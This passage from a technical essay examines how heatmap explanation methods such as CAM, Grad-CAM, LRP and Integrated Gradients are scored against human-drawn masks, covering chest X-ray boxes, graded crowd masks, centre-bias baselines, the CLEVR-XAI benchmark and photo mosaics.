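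The conventional threshold of 0.5 doesn't suit all methods equally. It makes CAM's boxes far too large. Raising CAM's threshold to 0.7 shrinks them to about twice the size of the radiologist's and lifts its accuracy from 0.527 to 0.588. When Qiu adjusted the thresholds to make both methods' boxes about the same size, PACE's lead over CAM fell to 0.050, so about half of the original lead came from CAM's oversized boxes. But 0.7 is no better as a universal threshold, because it halves CAM's accuracy from 0.141 to 0.071 at the stricter IoU standard of 0.5.

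The same problem occurs with radar images. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) draws boxes from heatmaps of these images. On one image, a threshold of 45% of the maximum worked well, while 30% included too much background and a threshold above 45% covered only part of the object. The best threshold also differed from image to image, so any fixed value will misplace some boxes.

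Step 4 is also a convention. Qiu tried two alternatives to the largest patch: the patch that contains the heatmap's highest pixel, and a single box round all the patches. CAM and Grad-CAM barely changed, but PACE fell from 0.636 to 0.420 and 0.440, below both of them, because its heatmaps tend to break into several separate patches, while CAM's are usually one blob. A researcher who had tested only CAM would have concluded that the box rule hardly matters. Across thirteen variants of these methods, the more fragmented the heatmaps were, the more the box rule mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), though many of the variants share components, so this is weaker evidence than thirteen independent methods would give.

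### Boxes placed without the heatmap

Chest diseases tend to appear in particular places, so a box can score well without information from the network. Qiu measured this with three controls that kept the size of the model's predicted box but changed its position, by shifting it, placing it at random or centring it in the image. For each finding, the baseline was the best-scoring control.

For CAM, this baseline scored 0.371, which is 77% of CAM's own 0.484, even though its box ignores where the heatmap points. Cardiomegaly is the extreme case because the heart is always in much the same place. On an even weaker test, which requires only a tenth of the predicted box to lie inside the radiologist's, a position-only box passed on every cardiomegaly image. Qiu excluded cardiomegaly and compared the methods with their baselines on the other seven findings. Across three classifiers and both overlap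 tests, CAM and Grad-CAM reliably beat their baselines on only two to four of the seven.

Choosing the best of three controls on the same images gives the baseline a small unfair advantage, so the true counts may be somewhat higher. The test might also be too hard. Qiu's check used a different collection, CheXlocalize, in which two separate groups of radiologists outlined findings on the same X-rays. Qiu treated one group's outlines as predictions and the other's as ground truth. The radiologists beat position-only boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight usable findings, while CAM and Grad-CAM beat them on two or three in the same collection. The comparison slightly favours the radiologists because it includes only findings that both groups had marked.

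It also shows how loosely "the radiologist's region" is defined. The two groups had the same instructions, but one group's outlines were typically 68% as large as the other's. The radiologists won on seven of eight findings when the smaller outlines were used as predictions, but on only four when the same two sets of outlines swapped roles.

### No boxes left for tuning

All 984 boxes in ChestX-ray14 are on official test images. Anyone who uses these boxes to choose a threshold, a box rule or a network is therefore choosing it on the same images used for the reported score. That score is likely to be too high, and nobody can work out by how much from the benchmark alone.

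Qiu acknowledges making four such choices for PACE. As a check, Qiu split the patients in half, repeated the selection on one half and scored the winner on the other. The original configuration won again, and it beat CAM by 0.129 on the second half. But Qiu had already seen the results for both halves while designing the method, so the check shows only that the result doesn't depend on a few patients. A more demanding test applied PACE unchanged to CheXlocalize, where it beat Grad-CAM by 0.042 but lost to CAM by 0.056.

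Researchers working with ordinary photographs had run into the same problem earlier. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that some researchers had fixed the threshold, some had tuned it on the test set, and others had picked it by looking at a few examples. Choe and colleagues proposed tuning it on a small, separate set of images with boxes, and drew new boxes for this. When every method had the same tuning data and its own best threshold, five methods published after CAM showed no major improvement over it, although earlier papers had reported a rise from 49.4% to 62.3% on a standard set of bird photographs.

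This protocol reports each method's accuracy at the threshold that maximises it, and finding that threshold takes ground-truth boxes. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) objects that this overestimates performance, since a user with only image labels couldn't find the best threshold. Automatic rules for setting the threshold underestimate performance instead. For comparing explanation methods, I still prefer the best threshold, because it at least doesn't lower a method's score for the scale of its values.

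### Ten annotators in place of one outline

A box or an outline treats every pixel inside it as equally relevant, but people give some parts of an object more weight than others. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) tried to record these differences in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*. They showed each image to ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to circle the areas that explain the target object. Their benchmark covers 1,000 images from the PASCAL VOC collection, 100 from ImageNet, and some text documents.

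Stacking the ten drawings produces a graded map. If $k_p$ of the ten workers included pixel $p$, its grade is

$$g_p = \frac{k_p}{10}.$$

Mohseni and colleagues then set every pixel outside the object's exact outline to zero, to remove errors from shaky hands. This also removes any background that a worker circled on purpose, so an explanation scored against the finished map can never get credit for highlighting context.

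To score a heatmap, Mohseni and colleagues rescale it and the graded map, take the absolute difference at each pixel, and subtract the average difference from 1. The method needs no threshold, which removes one of the problems with the X-ray boxes, but it can give a blank heatmap a high score when the object is small. If the object fills 10% of the picture and the average runs over all pixels, a blank heatmap differs from the outline on only 10% of the pixels and scores 0.90. Mohseni and colleagues give non-overlapping maps an error of 1.0, which a plain average reaches only if the two maps together fill the picture. They may have divided by a smaller area, but they don't state one.

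Scoring against an outline instead of a graded map can reverse the ranking of two heatmaps. For example, a cat might cover 100 pixels, 25 of them on its face. All ten workers circle the face and two also circle the body, so the face has grade 1.0 and the body 0.2. One heatmap highlights only the face and the other the whole cat, both at full strength.

| Average error over the cat's pixels | Face only | Whole cat |
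|---|---|---|
| Against the outline | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Against the graded map | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Mohseni and colleagues computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and scored each heatmap against both kinds of mask. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896, so they gave similar rankings of the images under this one explanation method. The experiment didn't test whether the two kinds of mask would also lead to the same ranking of several explanation methods.

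They also asked 200 other workers to rate the heatmaps from 1 to 10 for how well the AI was explaining the object. The ratings had a correlation of 0.428 with the graded-map scores and 0.268 with the outline scores. The 0.268 looks like a mistake for 0.313. The paper also gives 0.268 as the intercept of the outline's regression line and 0.313 as its slope, and in the other two comparisons the correlation equals the slope. A correlation of 0.313 on 100 images would also have a p-value of about 0.002, which is the value printed beside the 0.428. If 0.313 is correct, the graded-map scores still have the higher correlation with the ratings, but by a smaller margin than the paper reports.

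Even the higher correlation, 0.428, accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings, although similar people supplied both the masks and the ratings.

The ratings had biases of their own:

- No heatmap received a rating below 3, although several scored below 0.3 against both masks. These were pictures with more than one cat or dog, in which the heatmap had found only one.
- Raters were harder on a heatmap for missing part of the object than for highlighting background.
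- They gave lower ratings to LIME, a method that divides the image into irregular patches and so produces blocky heatmaps, than to the smooth heatmaps of Grad-CAM. The mask scores did not account for the difference.

Mohseni and colleagues prefer a fixed mask to fresh ratings because of these biases, and a fixed mask is also easier to reuse. But the people who draw masks may have preferences too, and averaging ten people's drawings doesn't remove a preference that all ten share.

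### What a grade of 0.2 means

Each worker marked each pixel only as inside or outside the circle. No worker rated how much the cat's body mattered. Its grade of 0.2 comes from adding up the drawings and reflects how many workers circled it.

Different opinions can produce the same count. All ten workers may think the body matters a little but only two include it, or two may think it essential while the other eight think it irrelevant. Some may have circled the face and stopped there because the task paid by the set rather than by the minute. Pixels near the edge of a circled area also get middling grades because no two people draw the same curve. A scoring rule that compares heatmap values with grades treats all of these cases as a relevance of 0.2.

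This matters most when the heatmap correctly shows what the network uses. If a classifier relies equally on a cat's face and its striped body, an accurate heatmap gives both the same value. It then loses 0.8 on every body pixel because only two people circled the body. The scoring treats the body as less important to the network because fewer people marked it.

Averaging can also produce a map that reflects no expert's view. Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, asked three experts to mark the regions that make a photograph's composition horizontal, diagonal, centred and so on. The benchmark has 1,327 such tasks. The average Dice score between pairs of experts (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) was 0.95 for the rule of thirds, where the experts mark an off-centre subject. It was only 0.64 for horizontal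 compositions, often because one expert had marked the sky and another the ground below the same horizon. If two experts mark the sky and one marks the ground, averaging gives the sky 0.67 and the ground 0.33, which doesn't show that all three were pointing at the horizon.

Dadras and colleagues handle this by keeping all three masks and building two versions of the ground truth. One is a plain majority vote. For the other, the software first swaps the inside and outside of the second and third experts' masks wherever that makes them agree better with the first expert's. This fixes the horizon problem but lets the first expert overrule the other two. If the first expert marked the ground and both others marked the sky, the final mask covers the ground. The segmentation models they tested ranked in nearly the same order under both versions, so the choice made little difference on this benchmark.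 Releasing the separate masks is still better practice, because they can't be recovered from an average.

### Background, coverage, centring and cropping

Boxes are quick to draw because annotators don't have to trace an object's shape. An oval that touches all four sides of its box fills 79% of it, and a thin object lying diagonally fills far less. The rest of the box is background, but the mask labels it relevant. A heatmap that highlights the grass between a horse's legs therefore gets full credit for it in both the pointing game and mass accuracy.

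An outline removes that background, but when the score measures overlap, a heatmap must cover the whole object to score well. CAM tends to highlight an object's most distinctive parts, and Choe and colleagues describe how later localisation methods tried to correct this. Some hide or erase those parts during training, so the network must learn from the rest of the object. This is a reasonable way to find whole objects, but it makes little sense as a way to improve an explanation, because it changes the network that the heatmap is supposed to explain.

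Photographers' habit of centring the subject, which the previous section mentioned, also affects boxes and outlines. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) therefore includes a baseline that involves no learning: a smooth bump in the middle of every image. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives a formula for it. At a distance $d$ from the centre, the value is

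$$C = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

with $\sigma$ equal to a quarter of the image's width, followed by the usual rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 then gives a centred box that covers about a third of the image, and a threshold of 0.8 gives one that covers about 11%. Tuning the threshold is therefore enough to fit the box to the typical size of object in a collection. An explanation method whose threshold gets the same tuning should have to beat this bump before anyone credits it with finding objects.

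The centre bump's advantage depends on the size of the target. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* shows this on its 368 masks of edited regions, which are not human outlines, though the geometry is the same. It measures average precision, which is high when a heatmap ranks the mask's pixels above the others. For edits covering 1% to 5% of the picture, the best explanation method scored 0.098 higher than the bump. For edits covering more than 35%, the bump scored 0.160 higher, because an edit that large nearly always includes the middle. The last group has only 16 scenes, but the difference changes steadily across the sizes in between. A single average over all sizes mostly reflects the collection's mix of large and small targets.

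The July 2026 audit of those masks also found an alignment error that could affect any benchmark with photographs. The detector in the study shrinks each picture and crops it to the central square, which removes the ends of a tall or wide picture. The heatmap covers only that square, but the scoring code had stretched the heatmap over the whole picture before comparing it with the mask.

In a picture 750 pixels wide and 1,000 high, the detector sees the middle 750 rows. Stretching the heatmap over all 1,000 rows moves its top edge up by 125 pixels and its bottom edge down by 125, while its centre stays where it was. The mistake thus penalises heatmaps that point away from the centre and leaves a centre bump almost unharmed, as the corrected scores confirm:

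| Average precision on 368 masks | Stretched over the picture | Placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Centre bump | 0.497 | 0.491 |
| Best explanation method | 0.398 | 0.489 |
| Random heatmap | 0.131 | 0.175 |

The centre bump seemed clearly better than the best explanation method before the correction, but the two were level afterwards. In 98 of the 368 pictures, part of the mask also lay outside the square the detector received as input. No accurate heatmap can cover that part, so the corrected code leaves it out of the comparison.

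### When the network uses the background

Careful outlines, tuned thresholds and correct alignment could in principle fix all these faults. Even then, an accurate heatmap would lose points when the network uses something outside the mask, as with the watermark.

Choe and colleagues prove a version of this for data-based relevance. Suppose each patch of an image is scored by the true probability that the image shows a duck, given what is in that patch. This is the best heatmap that image labels alone could justify. A single threshold can separate the duck from its surroundings only if every part of the duck scores at least as high as every part of the background. But a patch of the duck's head might score 0.95, a patch of water 0.6, and a patch of the duck's feet 0.4, since the feet are seldom visible. Any threshold low enough to include the feet would then also include the water, so even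 this heatmap could not reproduce the duck's outline.

Whether the network *should* use the water is a separate question. Using context is sometimes legitimate. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a good classifier may need pixels well outside a box round the heart. But using context can also be a defect, as when a network recognises a hospital by the lettering in the corner of its X-rays and predicts the diseases common there. In both cases, a heatmap that accurately shows what the network used will disagree with the mask. In the hospital case, a heatmap that wrongly highlights the lungs would score better and hide the defect.

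The usual reply is that human masks measure plausibility, not fidelity. Mohseni and colleagues explicitly assume that the heatmaps are faithful and test only whether people would find them correct and complete. I think this reply is sound but limited, and there is now direct evidence that the distinction matters in practice.

Qiu covered one small square of each X-ray at a time, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and compared the resulting map with each heatmap. PACE had the highest accuracy against the radiologist's boxes at the lenient standard, but its heatmaps agreed least with the maps of score changes, partly because PACE mixes in a map from a network that the classifier never uses. The three methods ranked in the same order of agreement on all three classifiers. Someone choosing an explanation method by box accuracy alone would therefore have picked the least faithful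 of the three. Qiu describes PACE as a tool for finding disease, not as an explanation of the model.

Dadras and colleagues blurred the regions that their experts had marked and measured the effect on a network trained to recognise composition. The network's score for the correct label (before conversion to a probability) fell by 1.02, compared with 0.16 for random regions of the same size, so the experts' regions do matter to its output. But closer agreement with the experts didn't guarantee a larger effect. One set of automatic masks had a Dice score of 0.67 against the experts' regions and lowered the network's score by 0.55, while another had a Dice score of only 0.41 and lowered it by 0.71. The masks in the two sets differ in size, which may explain some of the difference.

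If a human mask measures plausibility, a higher score doesn't show that one explanation method is more accurate than another, though papers rarely accept this consequence. Human masks are also a rough measure of plausibility, since those of Mohseni and colleagues only weakly predicted what similar people thought of the same heatmaps. A score against a human mask is evidence about fidelity only if a separate test has shown that the network relies on the marked region, or if the images contain no other cue it could have used.

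## One question, several masks: CLEVR-XAI

Computer-generated scenes let the experimenter remove most of the other cues. Arras and colleagues built the CLEVR-XAI benchmark on this idea and described it in a 2020 preprint and a 2022 journal article. Each picture shows 3 to 10 objects at random positions on a plain grey surface. An object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, large or small, made of matte rubber or shiny metal, in one of eight colours. Every picture comes with questions, such as what the tiny cyan sphere is made of. A network receives the picture and a question and chooses among 28 possible answers, so it is still a classifier and the usual explanation methods work on it.

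The questions also make the test harder to pass by luck. A photograph in a classification benchmark usually has one main object, so a heatmap that highlights whatever stands out will tend to cover it. In CLEVR-XAI, two questions about the same picture can have different targets, so a heatmap that doesn't change with the question will miss at least one of them.

The benchmark has 10,000 pictures. Its 39,761 simple questions each ask for the shape, colour, size or material of one object, while its 100,000 complex questions also involve comparisons, counting and relative position. The tested model is a Relation Network, in which a small convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of features, a second network encodes the question, and the remaining layers process every pair of grid cells together with the question. Arras and colleagues trained it on the 70,000 training pictures in the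 original CLEVR collection. The model answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly.

### From a question to a set of masks

Object outlines in CLEVR-XAI are exact because they come from the same software that places the objects. It renders every scene a second time with the lights off and each object in a different flat colour. The remaining decision is which objects count as relevant.

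Each simple question has two masks. Single Object covers the object the question asks about, and All Objects covers everything except the background.

Complex questions need a rule. CLEVR stores each question with a program, a sequence of up to 24 basic operations that computes the answer from the list of objects in the scene. The masks come from the program's intermediate results. Take the question whether anything else is the same size as the shiny sphere, in a scene that Arras and colleagues work through:

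| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Start with the scene | every object |
| Keep the shiny objects | several, including a small brown sphere and a large purple cylinder |
| Keep the spheres among them | the small brown sphere |
| Confirm that exactly one is left | the small brown sphere |
| Find the others of the same size | a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube, all small |
| Is there at least one? | yes |

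The Unique mask contains every object that the program had to single out, which here is only the brown sphere. For Unique First-non-empty, the software reads the program backwards from the answer and adds the first non-empty set of objects it finds, which here adds the three other small objects. Union adds the results of all other operations after the program's first one. This adds the large purple cylinder, which was a candidate only because it is shiny. All Objects adds every remaining object.

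Each mask therefore contains the one before it. The masks cover 2.0, 2.5, 4.8 and 6.5 objects on average. Some questions have no object to single out, so the *CLEVR-XAI* repository lists a Unique mask for only 89,873 of the complex questions.

None of these masks is clearly the right one for the example. One other small object is enough to answer yes, so a network could answer from the sphere and the grey cube alone. The Unique mask omits that cube, and the next mask includes two objects such a network wouldn't need. The program is one valid way to reach the answer, but a trained network need not follow it. Arras and colleagues provide several masks because they accept that complex questions have no unique set of relevant objects. When they score heatmaps for complex questions, they leave out counting questions, which the network answers less reliably, and questions where the correct answer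 is that no such object exists.

### What a larger mask does to the scores

The table gives scores on the simple questions that the network answered correctly. The third column is the difference between the first two. Four of the methods have not been described yet. Excitation Backprop is a form of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Deconvnet does the same under a looser rule. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture.

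| Method | Mass, target only | Mass, all objects | Mass on the other objects | Rank, target only | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
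| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Chance level | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

LRP beats Integrated Gradients by 0.14 when the mask covers only the target, but trails it by 0.01 when the mask covers all objects. Both methods put almost no relevance on the background. They differ in how much they put on objects the question does not ask about, which counts as correct under the larger mask. The same happens with complex questions, where LRP leads by 0.15 with the Unique mask, 0.14 with Unique First-non-empty and 0.04 with Union, but trails by 0.01 with All Objects.

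Every mass score rises with the larger mask, and this is a matter of arithmetic. If mask $M$ lies inside a larger mask $M'$ and no heatmap value is negative, then

$$\sum_{p \in M'} r_p \;\geq\; \sum_{p \in M} r_p,$$

while the total relevance in the denominator stays the same. Enlarging a mask can therefore never lower mass accuracy.

Rank accuracy can fall, because the number of pixels it examines grows with the mask. Suppose $h$ of the top $K$ pixels lie in the small mask and $h'$ of the top $K'$ lie in the large one. The number of hits cannot shrink, but the score drops whenever

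$$\frac{h' - h}{K' - K} < \frac{h}{K},$$

that is, whenever the additional pixels hit the mask at a lower rate than the first $K$ did. The network's input has 128 by 128 pixels, of which the target covers 428 on average and all objects together cover 2,654. For SmoothGrad, a score of 0.49 on the target means about 210 hits, and 0.34 on all objects means about 900. The extra 2,226 pixels thus brought some 690 hits, a rate of only 0.31. (This is rough, since it multiplies averages.) SmoothGrad's strongest values mostly sit on objects, but its weaker ones are scattered over the background, and the larger mask forces the score to count them.

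Arras and colleagues conclude that the methods rank in largely the same order across masks. This holds for the top three, but not for Grad-CAM. When the mask changes from the target to all objects, Grad-CAM rises in rank accuracy from last of the eleven methods in their tables to sixth, overtaking SmoothGrad and the plain gradient.

The small mask is the more demanding test, and it can reveal a fault that the all-objects mask misses. In *BEAM*, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) built classifiers whose correct explanations they knew exactly, and found that explanation methods highlight every instance of a concept even when only some instances contribute to the output. This fault would not lower a heatmap's score against the all-objects mask.

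### Large targets flatter weak methods

Arras and colleagues repeated the test on targets of more than 1,000 pixels, about 6% of the picture. This excludes all the small objects, which cover no more than 548 pixels, and most of the large ones. The plain gradient's mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.82, which moved it from eighth place to fourth, just ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.80. LRP had less room to improve and rose from 0.85 to 0.91, so its lead over the gradient shrank from 0.36 to 0.09.

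The higher chance level explains little of this, because it rises by only a few hundredths. Arras and colleagues suggest that large, unobstructed objects make the questions easier, but another of their results counts against this being the main reason the gradient improved. When they kept only the questions on which the network was almost certain of its answer (a probability above 0.99999), the gradient improved by just 0.02, while LRP improved by 0.05. If easier questions were the main reason, this filter should have helped the gradient more. The improvement is probably due to object size, because relevance that is misplaced by a few pixels is more likely to fall outside a small object than a large one.

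Object size also affects other benchmarks. *Score-CAM* (2019) measured the share of relevance inside a bounding box, and calls ImageNet photographs that the object nearly fills unsuitable for this measure. *SVD-Fusion CAM* found that its ranking by intersection over union reversed for small targets at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, because large targets favour diffuse heatmaps.

### Ten ways to merge three colour channels

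Arras and colleagues tried ten rules for combining a pixel's three channel values into the single non-negative number that the scores need. Arras's released scoring code defines six of them, and the other four set negative values to zero first. The table applies all ten to a pixel with the values 2, −3 and 0.

| Rule | Values as they are | Negative values set to zero first |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, then absolute value | 1 | not used |
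| Sum, with a negative total set to zero | 0 | not used |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 5 | 2 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 3.6 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 13 | 4 |

The same pixel can thus count as 0 or as 13. For mass accuracy, the choice that matters most is whether to square. Suppose the mask has ten pixels with relevance 10 and the picture has ninety other pixels with relevance 1. The mask contains 100 of the 190 units of relevance, so mass accuracy is 0.53. After squaring, it contains 1,000 of 1,090 units, and mass accuracy is 0.92. Rank accuracy is 1.0 in both cases, because squaring doesn't change the order of non-negative values.

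A sum of squares, with or without the zeroing step, gave the best mass accuracy for the methods with three channels. For the plain gradient, the best setting also squared the gradient beforehand, so the published 0.49 comes from fourth powers of the gradient.

In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023) ran LRP on the simple questions with two of the rules. Mass accuracy was 0.75 with the sum of squares (negative values set to zero first) but only 0.34 with the largest absolute value. Rank accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.70 and 0.71 respectively.

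Squaring also changes what the score means. Integrated Gradients values add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the picture and the reference image. A plain sum over the channels preserves this property, so a pixel's value is still its contribution to the output. After squaring, "85% of the relevance" no longer corresponds to 85% of any quantity the network computed. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) still lists channel pooling among the open problems of explanation methods. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) avoids part of the problem with a variant of mass accuracy that counts only positive relevance, but the resulting scores are not comparable with the published CLEVR-XAI figures.

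### Settings chosen with the answer in view

For each explanation method and each score, Arras and colleagues chose the merging rule that did best against the Single Object mask. They chose each method's other settings the same way, then reported the winning scores on the same questions they had used to choose them. They disclose this and add that an ideal explanation method would have no settings to tune.

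Because the settings were chosen this way, the table shows how well each method can do when its user already has the masks. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a grey reference image, but 0.27 with the black one that its inventors used, which would put it below the plain gradient. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy at the settings its inventors recommend, leaving it about level with the gradient. The risk that a setting wins by chance is a minor concern here, unlike with the 984 X-ray boxes, because about 39,000 correctly answered questions leave an uncertainty of only about 0.002 in an average.

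The methods also had unequal chances to improve. SmoothGrad had five noise levels, four sample sizes, four variants and ten merging rules, or up to 800 combinations. Grad-CAM had three layer options.

Integrated Gradients multiplies its accumulated gradient by the difference between a pixel and the reference image. The floor in these scenes is grey, so a grey reference image makes both that difference and the floor's relevance close to zero, however much the network depends on the floor. Part of the method's 0.97 against all objects therefore comes from the formula. Arras and colleagues make the same point about Gradient×Input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. They say it would probably have done better if they had shifted the pixel values so that the background was near zero.

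Tuning against a mask also favours settings that fit the assumption behind the mask. If the network uses neighbouring objects a little when it identifies the target, a setting that shows this accurately would score lower than one that hides it. The complex questions offer some protection because Arras and colleagues reused the settings from the simple ones, but the pictures and the network are the same.

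### Does the network look at the target?

The Single Object mask is based on the assumption that the network takes its answer mainly from the object the question asks about. Arras and colleagues tested this with questions about colour. The network might infer an object's size from its surroundings and its shape from its shadow, but it can only get the colour from the object itself. If the network used other regions to answer the other kinds of question, heatmaps should fit the mask noticeably better for colour questions than for the rest.

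Mass accuracy was mostly similar on colour questions and on all simple questions. LRP scored 0.87 on colour questions and 0.85 on all simple questions, Integrated Gradients 0.70 and 0.71, and the plain gradient 0.49 on both. Guided Backprop scored higher on all simple questions than on colour questions (0.64 against 0.58), while SmoothGrad scored lower (0.55 against 0.60). Arras and colleagues conclude that the network focuses on the target whatever the question asks.

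The result supports that conclusion only indirectly, because the evidence consists of heatmaps from the methods being tested. A method that highlights the named object regardless of where the network found its answer would also score the same on both sets of questions. Even a colour question requires the network to find the right object before reading off its colour. The check covers only the second step, and it doesn't show which of the object's pixels the network used.

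A more direct test would be to render the scene again without one of the other objects and check whether the network's score changes. Arras and colleagues avoid altered images, but a CLEVR scene with one fewer object is usually still an ordinary CLEVR scene.

When the network answers wrongly, the mask can give a faithful heatmap a low score. Asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball in a scene that also contained a small brown cylinder, the network answered brown. All eleven heatmaps put 0.0 of their mass on the ball. They highlighted the wrong object the network had relied on, as a faithful explanation should, but received the lowest possible score. This is why Arras and colleagues exclude wrong answers. In another scene, the network called a small purple cube near a large blue cube blue. LRP put 0.37 of its mass on the purple cube, and the plain gradient put 0.94 there. Judging by the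 answer, LRP was probably closer to what the network relied on, but the gradient scores higher against the mask.

The masks also leave out shadows. Arras and colleagues admit that the network could use them, for example to tell a cube from a cylinder, but say they preferred realistic lighting to a cleaner, more artificial scene. When they shrank the masks to the network's input size, they counted every pixel the object touched, which adds a margin too thin to cover a whole shadow. Shadows don't help answer colour questions, so the gradient's identical scores suggest that shadows are not the main reason so much of its relevance falls on the background. Shadows could partly explain the increase for Guided Backprop.

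### Why Grad-CAM came last

Grad-CAM's 0.09 is the most surprising number in the benchmark, because Schulz and colleagues had found the method far ahead of the plain gradient on ImageNet photographs. It is this low even though Arras and colleagues discarded the questions for which Grad-CAM produced a blank heatmap.

Grad-CAM's low scores are partly due to its coarse resolution. The network's four convolutional layers reduce the picture to a 7 by 7 grid, in which each cell corresponds to about 330 pixels. A small target covers 189 pixels on average. Even if Grad-CAM activated exactly one cell, centred on the target, stretching the map to full size would leave only about 0.4 of the mass inside a square of the target's area. For a target of 1,000 pixels, the figure would be above 0.9. With targets that large, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, level with the plain gradient. This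 is consistent with Grad-CAM's better results on photographs. However, its mass accuracy reached only 0.29, so the coarse grid cannot be the only cause of the low scores.

The merging rules account for some of the rest. Grad-CAM needs no merging because it returns a single non-negative number per pixel, so it was the only method whose values were not squared.

The larger problem is probably that Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, which doesn't suit this network. Many image classifiers average each feature grid before a final linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. In the Relation Network, the question enters only after the convolutional layers, and the gradient at each position reflects which object the question selects. Averaging discards that information. Arras and colleagues also blame the averaging, and the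 table supports their explanation. Only 28% of the relevance that Grad-CAM places on objects is on the target, compared with 62% to 89% for the other methods. Spreading relevance evenly over all objects would give 16%.

The same calculation helps Guided Backprop, which *Score-CAM* left out of its comparison because Guided Backprop works much like an edge detector. On a plain floor, an edge detector would highlight every object. Guided Backprop put 81% of its on-object relevance on the target, so its heatmaps depend on the question. Earlier tests that scrambled a network's weights had produced the opposite result, with Grad-CAM and the gradient passing and Guided Backprop failing. Arras and colleagues attribute the conflict to the altered networks in those tests. But the two kinds of test measure different things, and a method could find the right object and still respond too little to changes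 in the weights.

Grad-CAM also explains a late layer, while the other methods here trace relevance back to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, therefore compare methods at several layers of the network and find that Integrated Gradients performs well once they smooth its heatmaps. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), makes fair comparison one of its three aims. CLEVR-XAI does not control for layer, so its low Grad-CAM scores are good evidence against using Grad-CAM on a Relation Network with small targets, but only weak evidence against using it elsewhere.

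### How far the ranking carries over

Wojciech Samek co-authored the benchmark and helped develop LRP, so LRP's first place needs independent confirmation. In *benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, he says he was extremely happy to see the method from his own project among the best.

The retest by Pahde and colleagues is only partly independent, because Samek is also an author of that paper. It confirms that LRP and Excitation Backprop find the targets of simple questions, but their ranking is unstable. On the network as trained, Excitation Backprop roughly matched LRP in mass accuracy (0.76 to 0.75), and on complex questions, with the Union mask, it scored much higher in rank accuracy (0.66 to 0.54). Pahde and colleagues then merged the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate values, into the neighbouring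 layers. After this change, LRP scored higher in mass accuracy on simple questions (0.83 to 0.70). Arras and colleagues had tried such merging and seen no benefit.

The merged network computes exactly the same function as the original, so its output depends on the same pixels. The mask is also unchanged. The 0.08 shift in LRP's score therefore comes entirely from how the network represents that function.

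All these results also come from one type of network. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) used pixel removal instead of masks to compare eight explanation methods on six architectures and four datasets. The methods' rankings could differ between settings, and stayed stable only across different stages of the same training run. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) describes several benchmarks, including CLEVR-XAI, as limited in the range of methods tested and the difficulty of the problems.

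*AGOP as Explanation* (2026) trained an ordinary image classifier on CLEVR-XAI pictures without the questions. Accuracy was about 58%, because the same picture can have different answers depending on the question. The paper therefore kept 4,952 scenes in which at least 60% of the objects shared the same material, and accuracy rose to 91.5%. It scored heatmaps against the All Objects mask. One of its two methods uses a single map computed from the whole training set, and the other uses the gradient to adjust that map to each picture. The single map scored higher, so under this mask a heatmap that is the same for every picture can beat one that is adjusted to each. The paper attributes this to objects of the dominant material, which tend to occupy similar regions from one scene to the next.

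## Images assembled so that the relevant region is known

CLEVR-XAI requires a rendering program, questions for every picture and a network trained on its scenes. To test explanations of an ordinary photograph classifier, researchers can instead assemble images from existing photographs. They arrange photographs of different classes in a grid, or insert an object or a watermark into a photograph. Because they know where they put each piece, they can make the mask without outlining anything by hand.

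### Photographs in a grid

A mosaic is a grid of photographs in which the cells showing the target class serve as the mask. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, use two rows of two. Two cells show the target class, say cats, and the other two show photographs from randomly chosen other classes. Each photograph keeps its usual 224 by 224 pixels, so the mosaic measures 448 by 448. The network receives the whole mosaic, and the explanation method has to explain the score for "cat". If $R(x_i)$ is the sum of positive relevance in cell $x_i$, and the cats are in $x_1$ and $x_2$, then

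$$\text{Focus} = \frac{R(x_1) + R(x_2)}{R(x_1) + R(x_2) + R(x_3) + R(x_4)}.$$

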